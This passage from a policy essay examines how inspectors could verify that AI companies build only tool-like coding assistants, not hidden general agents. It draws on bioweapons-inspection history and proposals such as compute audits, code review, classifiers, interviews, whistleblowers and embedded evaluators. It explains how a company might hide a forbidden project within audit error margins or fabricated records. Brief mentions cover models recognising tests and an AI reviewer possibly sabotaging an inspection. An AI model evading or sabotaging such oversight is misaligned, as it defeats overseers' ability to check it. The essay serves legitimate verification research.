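The shared resources are the main reason to take the possibility seriously. A popular coding product could plausibly use an enormous amount of computing power, whereas Iraq's hospitals could not have used 39 tonnes of growth media. It is also difficult to tell from the outside what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that measurements such as power consumption would be reliable against an owner determined to mislead inspectors.

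The work would leave no physical residue, either. Al Hakam's dump sites still held anthrax spores in 1996, but a trained model is a set of files, and a building that has housed it looks the same afterwards. The model is also as easy to copy as a culture of bacteria, so if a company deleted a forbidden agent in front of inspectors, the inspectors could not be sure that it was the only copy.

AI companies have good reasons to restrict access to their models and training methods. Competitors would like to have them, as Anthropic's reason for the redactions indicates. Al Hakam's guard towers were odd for a feed plant, but restricted access would be normal at an AI company, so an inspector could not treat it as evidence of a forbidden program.

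### Why it might fail

A cover story would protect unfinished research much better than a finished agent. A peaceful purpose is a legal defence under the BWC but would not be one under a tool-only rule. Once an inspector had shown that a system pursued goals across many kinds of work with little direction, it would not matter that the company called it a coding assistant. For this to work, the inspector would need access to the system, and the rule would need to clearly define the line between a tool and an agent.

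Inspectors would also know where to start, because the companies best able to build a general agent are already well known, unlike Al Hakam before the Gulf War. Scher proposes that a treaty treat developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic as "high-risk organizations" because of their expertise and resources. The term refers to what they could do and does not accuse them of wrongdoing. A list of such organizations would not include a secret government project with its own data centre, but that project would not need a coding product as cover.

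A competitive general agent would probably require large training runs, even if the early ideas did not. A leading coding company would therefore be a more plausible cover than a small firm, because it already carries out large runs for its product, while the small firm's sales could not pay for them. Roodeplaat could do serious harm with a small laboratory, but a small AI firm would need somebody to supply and pay for its computers.

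Digital work also generates records. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes how OpenAI sorted its coding agents' activity into six phases of research, from choosing a direction to communicating the results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a second post in November, tracks experiments, code changes and the cost of agents relative to human labour. OpenAI collected these figures to manage and describe its own work, but an inspector with similar records could see whether a supposed coding project had spent months on something else. However, the company being inspected would control those records and could produce new ones, as Iraq did when it "recreated" delivery documents.

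Using a hidden agent might also expose it. A government can store a biological weapon for years, but a company gains little from an agent it never uses. Once the company used the agent, its products might improve faster than its declared staff and computing power could explain. But nobody can predict very well how fast they should improve. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain. If assessors with weeks of access to a cooperative company could not be more precise, a sudden improvement would justify questioning a company but not concluding that it had hidden an agent.

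The staff would probably be the greatest danger to a cover. Pasechnik exposed Biopreparat by defecting, and Lourens helped expose Project Coast by applying for amnesty. Most AI researchers can change employers far more easily than a Soviet scientist could leave the country, and they would know from public debate what the rule prohibited. Scher informally estimates that criminal penalties would reduce work on the most advanced AI to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. Someone willing to build agents today might refuse, or report the project, once the work was a crime.

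This protection would weaken if AI systems took over the research, because fewer people would be involved who could resign or apply for amnesty. Scher expects that a secret project would then need computing power but few or no human experts. That had not happened by November 2026, when OpenAI's agents rarely did high-level planning and people still chose which ideas to pursue. A company secretly building a general agent would have needed at least a few employees who knew what they were building.

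## How inspectors could check an AI developer's declared products

A company with a successful coding assistant could account for its programmers, chips and most of its software by pointing to the product. An inspector looking for a forbidden agent project would need to know what those people and chips had been doing from week to week. Researchers have proposed several ways to find out, though mostly for treaties that would halt AI progress.

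The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, and would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would cover runs that were ordinary by 2025, since DeepSeek-R1 took about 4×10²⁴ operations. Outside monitored buildings, nobody could gather more than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) or their equivalent. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. The treaty would also forbid some research into training methods, because better methods produce a more capable model from the same number of operations.

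Inspectors would have a simpler job under this treaty than under a tool-only rule. The treaty would let a company keep selling its existing coding assistant but not train a much larger one, so a big training run would be a violation whatever its purpose. A tool-only rule would let the company train better coding assistants, so an inspector who found a big run would still have to establish what it had produced.

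In June 2026, Scher followed the treaty with a catalogue of 28 ways to verify limits on research. Eight are for finding secret projects, twelve for monitoring organisations that have declared themselves, five for checking declared chips, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Scher considers three kinds of violator: a secret government project, an established and generally law-abiding company, and rogue academics. A cover institution combines features of the first two, because it is an established company with a secret project inside. Inspectors would therefore need to combine the methods for declared companies with some of those for secret projects.

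*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "layers" of verification. Three rely on hardware: security features built into AI chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The layers are largely independent, so a violator would have to defeat all of them. But the hardware layers need much more research before they could withstand a determined cheat, and the paper rates the effectiveness of the other three as unclear.

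### A balance of computing power

An inspector could compare a company's computing power with its declared uses, much as UNSCOM did with Iraq's growth media. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe the records this would take. The company would log every job its chips ran, with the time and the type of chip. For a research job, the log would also name the owner, the code and the data, and link to any AI agent that started the job. The company would publish the total hours in each category, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

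Dean and Larsen want to slow AI development, so their categories separate work that makes AI more capable from work that does not. In their example of a company under no such limit, 64% of computing power goes to research that improves capabilities and 19% to serving customers. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that a tool-only rule would be difficult to check, because a company could plausibly attribute nearly all of that 64% to improving a coding assistant. The log would need to record which product each research job was for, and the inspector would have to check a sample of these entries against the code and data.

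The size of the job also matters. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s, each doing 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together they do about 3.5×10²⁴ operations a day. In 2025, Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the draft treaty, studied the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher reports that around half of them had needed fewer than eight H100s or their equivalent, or roughly 10²¹ operations in total. An experiment of that size would use about 0.03% of the fleet's daily capacity.

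No audit would account for every chip-hour. Dean and Larsen argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if the company had strong reasons to mislead the auditor. The last column of the table assumes that 6% of the fleet could go unexplained indefinitely.

| Activity | Operations | Time on the whole fleet | Time on 6% of the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiment | 10²¹ | 25 seconds | 7 minutes |
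| Smallest run the draft treaty would monitor | 10²² | 4 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Smallest run the draft treaty would ban | 10²⁴ | 7 hours | 5 days |
| Large training run | 5×10²⁶ | 145 days | 6.6 years |

Accounting can therefore catch a large training run but not a small experiment. A company could not hide 145 days of its whole fleet's computing from an audit of this quality, but thousands of small experiments could fit within the audit's margin of error. The company could also run these experiments without using the fleet, since the 16 chips that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored could finish one in under two days.

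On a fleet this size, a run of 10²⁴ operations, which the treaty would ban, would fit within the 6% error in less than a week. Inspectors enforcing that limit would have to examine individual jobs as well as totals. A tool-only rule might require the same, depending on how many operations it takes to turn an existing coding model into a general agent. If a company could do this with a short additional run, inspectors who checked only the balance would miss the most important step. The 145-day figure applies only to a company that trains its agent from scratch.

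The log would also need an independent check, because the company would write it. Baker and colleagues suggest using sensors to estimate how much computing a data centre has done, then comparing the estimate with the declared total. Separate, physically secured chips could rerun some of the declared jobs to check the declared results. This requires less of the sensors than working out a job's purpose from its power use, but it still has unsolved technical problems.

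The records inspectors would need are closer to ready. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its computing power, and proposes that outside evaluators monitor such figures. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Anthropic had planned to examine how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety as part of METR's autumn 2026 assessment, but that Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Whatever the reason, an inspector could not rely on an arrangement that the inspected company was free to narrow.

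### Reviewing training runs and code

Once inspectors had used the balance to identify a large run, they would need to find out what it was training. Scher proposes that developers submit the code they use for training on monitored chips, so that inspectors can look for new methods. A team might invent a method on a few hidden chips, but to make full use of it the team would want a large, monitored cluster, and the method would then appear in the submitted code.

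A new training method would not violate a tool-only rule, and a coding assistant and a general agent might share most of their training code. Inspectors could learn more from the training data, since it might include tasks that the declared product did not need. But they would need proof that the data they saw was the data the company had used. Researchers have proposed ways to prove this, but Scher says they need more work before inspectors could rely on them. Even a complete record of the data would not show that a model was more than a coding assistant if it had learned to do general work from programming tasks alone.

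Inspectors could also have an AI system screen all of a company's code, experiment logs and research documents. If the system reported only possible violations, it would protect trade secrets in much the same way as managed access. Developers already use AI tools to look for bugs and security flaws, and some of those tools could be adapted. But inspectors would have to make sure that the review ran every time and that nobody could trick the system. Scher adds that the system must not try to sabotage the inspection. Since forbidden code would be rare, most of the system's warnings would be false, and people would have to follow them up.

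Two simpler measures would help inspectors check a project's history. A company could register its research plans before starting work, which would mainly prevent accidental violations. Registration would also make deliberate violations harder to excuse, because a violation would mean that either the authority had misjudged the plan or the company had bypassed registration. The company could also keep meeting notes, code changes and computing records for inspectors to request. Scher considers this record-keeping easier to introduce than resident auditors but weaker as evidence. One version uses a cryptographically signed record of the company's software, which would make it difficult to invent a convincing history afterwards, as Iraq tried to do for Al Hakam.

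### Monitoring and testing the models

Scher suggests using automatic classifiers to catch a company that uses its own coding assistant for forbidden research. The classifiers would check what people and agents ask a model to do, which tools it uses and what it produces. AI companies already run classifiers to detect other kinds of misuse, so extending them to forbidden research would be fairly easy. Proving to an outsider that the classifiers covered every use would be much harder, because a model can run on relatively few chips and the method works only on chips that inspectors monitor. Users might also disguise their requests.

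A tool-only rule would also make it harder for the classifier to detect prohibited work, because engineers could lawfully ask a coding assistant to help improve a coding assistant. A request to write a training program might serve either the permitted product or a prohibited project. Classifiers would be more useful for distinctive requests, such as designing tests of whether a model can run a business unattended.

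Inspectors might also be unable to read some conversations, because Dean and Larsen's proposed log would contain no transcripts from customers whose contracts forbid the company from keeping their data. Inspectors could still see how much computing power those accounts used. If the company used such an account for its own work, the amount might reveal this.

Inspectors could also test the models. Under a treaty that halted AI progress, an improvement would suggest that somebody had broken the limits on computing power or research. Under a tool-only rule, inspectors would expect coding assistants to improve, so they would instead look for abilities that the assistants' declared training could not explain. Scher warns that a surprising score would not prove a violation, since researchers cannot yet predict well how changes in training affect a model's abilities, and models increasingly recognise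 when they are being tested.

A company could not use tests to prove its innocence either. Tests can show that a model is able to do a task, but a model that fails might succeed with better instructions or a little more training. Scher notes that nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what an AI system can do. If a rule separated tools from agents by capability, honest companies would therefore be unable to produce the evidence they needed.

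Inspectors can test only the models they receive. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside tests often come too late, shortly before a model's release, when the company may have been using it internally for a long time. A company would have no reason to prepare a hidden agent for release. Access has improved somewhat. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. The companies took part voluntarily, and a tester with this access still needs a way to confirm which internal model is the most capable.

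### Auditors, interviews and whistleblowers

A resident auditor could notice things that an occasional visitor would miss, such as a product team that spent three weeks on something else. The closest precedent is in nuclear power. Scher points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. But a power plant's equipment is large and fixed in place, so an auditor can walk around it. At an AI company, permitted and forbidden work may look the same on a programmer's screen, so the auditor would need access to internal messages, computing records and ordinary conversations.

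Interviews would let inspectors compare what people in different teams said about the same project. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to question staff at a site. In 1991, technicians at Vector, the Soviet institute in Koltsovo, revealed work on smallpox that their superiors then tried to explain away. But inspectors have to reach somebody who knows about the work. Only 30 of Vector's 4,200 staff had official knowledge of the weapons program, so 15 interviews with randomly chosen employees would have had about a one-in-ten chance of reaching any of them. Inspectors would have needed almost 100 interviews for an even chance, and the person they found might have lied.

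Inspectors could improve those odds by interviewing people whose work did not fit the declared product, such as an accountant writing training tasks for a coding company. They would also have to ask good questions. METR (2026) reviewed a report in which Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that its models could not yet automate research. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". The survey asked staff to judge a model's abilities, which is hard. Employees should find it easier to say what they trained last month and who asked them to.

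Scher also suggests having at least five employees from different divisions sign statements that no forbidden research is under way. This would be cheap, but Scher expects it to fail against a highly competent violator. Five random employees at Vector would have had a 96% chance of including nobody who officially knew. The statements would be more useful if the people who approved computing budgets also signed, because they would have to know about a large run or explain why they did not.

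Scher prefers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering for finding secret projects, and automated reviews of code and model use for checking declared companies. A project hidden inside a declared company could escape an automated review if it used computers outside the review system, so whistleblowers would matter there too. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Under this kind of scheme, a tip that leads to no penalty earns no reward, which should discourage some false reports. Scher would also consider asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

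The weapons cases support the preference for insiders, though insiders can come forward late. Pasechnik told the British which institutes to visit and what to look for, but he defected 16 years after the Soviet government set up Biopreparat. Lourens spoke to investigators more than four years after South Africa began winding up Project Coast. Some insiders were also wrong or dishonest, like the engineer who claimed Iraq had mobile weapons plants.

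Intelligence agencies did worse when they had no insider or inspection to support them. Foreign agencies missed Al Hakam and sent inspectors to the wrong Iraqi sites, and the American evidence against Al Shifa now looks unreliable. Intelligence is probably more effective than the record suggests, since governments keep some successes secret. Historians also cannot study programs that nobody revealed, so the record may overstate the value of whistleblowers.

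Baker and colleagues judge the effectiveness of whistleblower programs and intelligence gathering to be unclear, which seems fairer on this evidence than a strong preference for both. A whistleblower program would be worth setting up early because it needs no new technology and could direct inspectors to a team or a set of records. Intelligence would be more useful for deciding where to inspect than for deciding who was guilty. Scher expects AI research to leave fewer signs for intelligence agencies than weapons programs did, since only chips and data centres have much of a physical presence. An agency watching a known company could at least look for unusual chip rentals or hiring.

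### What embedded evaluators could see in late 2026

Some AI companies have already let outsiders work inside them to assess safety, though not to look for forbidden projects. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people received company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require some redactions.

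Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some information would help malicious users and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. An inspector would want this commercial information to compare a company's resources with its declared product, so evaluators with confidential access could check the declaration much more thoroughly than anyone relying on public records.

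For METR's autumn assessment, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held around 15 interviews between 12 August and 29 October. Bot Mutiny reports that the team also reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. An inspector could begin a material balance with the same data. Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders largely have to trust METR's judgment of what the data showed.

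METR has shown some willingness to disagree with its host. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but added that the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. However, METR acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. One member of the autumn team had also received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. A treaty inspector would need protection from both the risk of losing access and the influence of job offers from inspected companies.

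OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the terms for two of them. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) collects details on all four.

| Organisation | Subject of the assessment | Access or terms |
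|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from during training, and records of its attempts at tasks |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, with at least one internal-only model |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

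METR's part would be the most useful for checking a declared product. Records of a model's attempts during training would show what kinds of work it was being trained to do, and whether that work matched what the company sold. But METR can study only the training run it has agreed on with OpenAI. An inspector looking for a hidden project would need to choose the run, or at least see a complete list of runs.

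OpenAI also limits what the evaluators can learn from its staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That would seriously hinder a whistleblower. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that the evaluators could ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet existed for this kind of work, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with them.

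Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. These terms would prevent a company from presenting an incomplete assessment as complete, though readers might still not learn what was missing.

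Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, where a hidden agent would most likely be. Its complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside the research teams would see them. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and it will report which requests for more access OpenAI declined. Mowshowitz welcomes the program because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but considers it well short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

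### What the law requires developers to disclose

Companies have so far given outsiders this access mostly by choice. Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says its program fulfills its commitments under the accord.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, imposes some duties concerning models that developers use only internally. As enacted in 2025, it requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal models. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of those internal risks every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. The law protects certain employees who report serious dangers. But developers must publish a report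 on a new model only when they make it available to others. A company could comply without publishing a list of its internal models or disclosing what it used its computers for.

Dean and Larsen recommend that companies add figures on computing power to their SB 53 frameworks, then move the figures to financial disclosures or another channel where a false statement would bring serious legal liability. They expect executives and directors would then check the figures carefully before publishing them. These checks could expose a small group using the company's computers without its leaders' knowledge, though Dean and Larsen concede that such a group might still escape notice. If the leaders had approved the project, they would know the figures were false, and the outside auditor would have to discover the deception.
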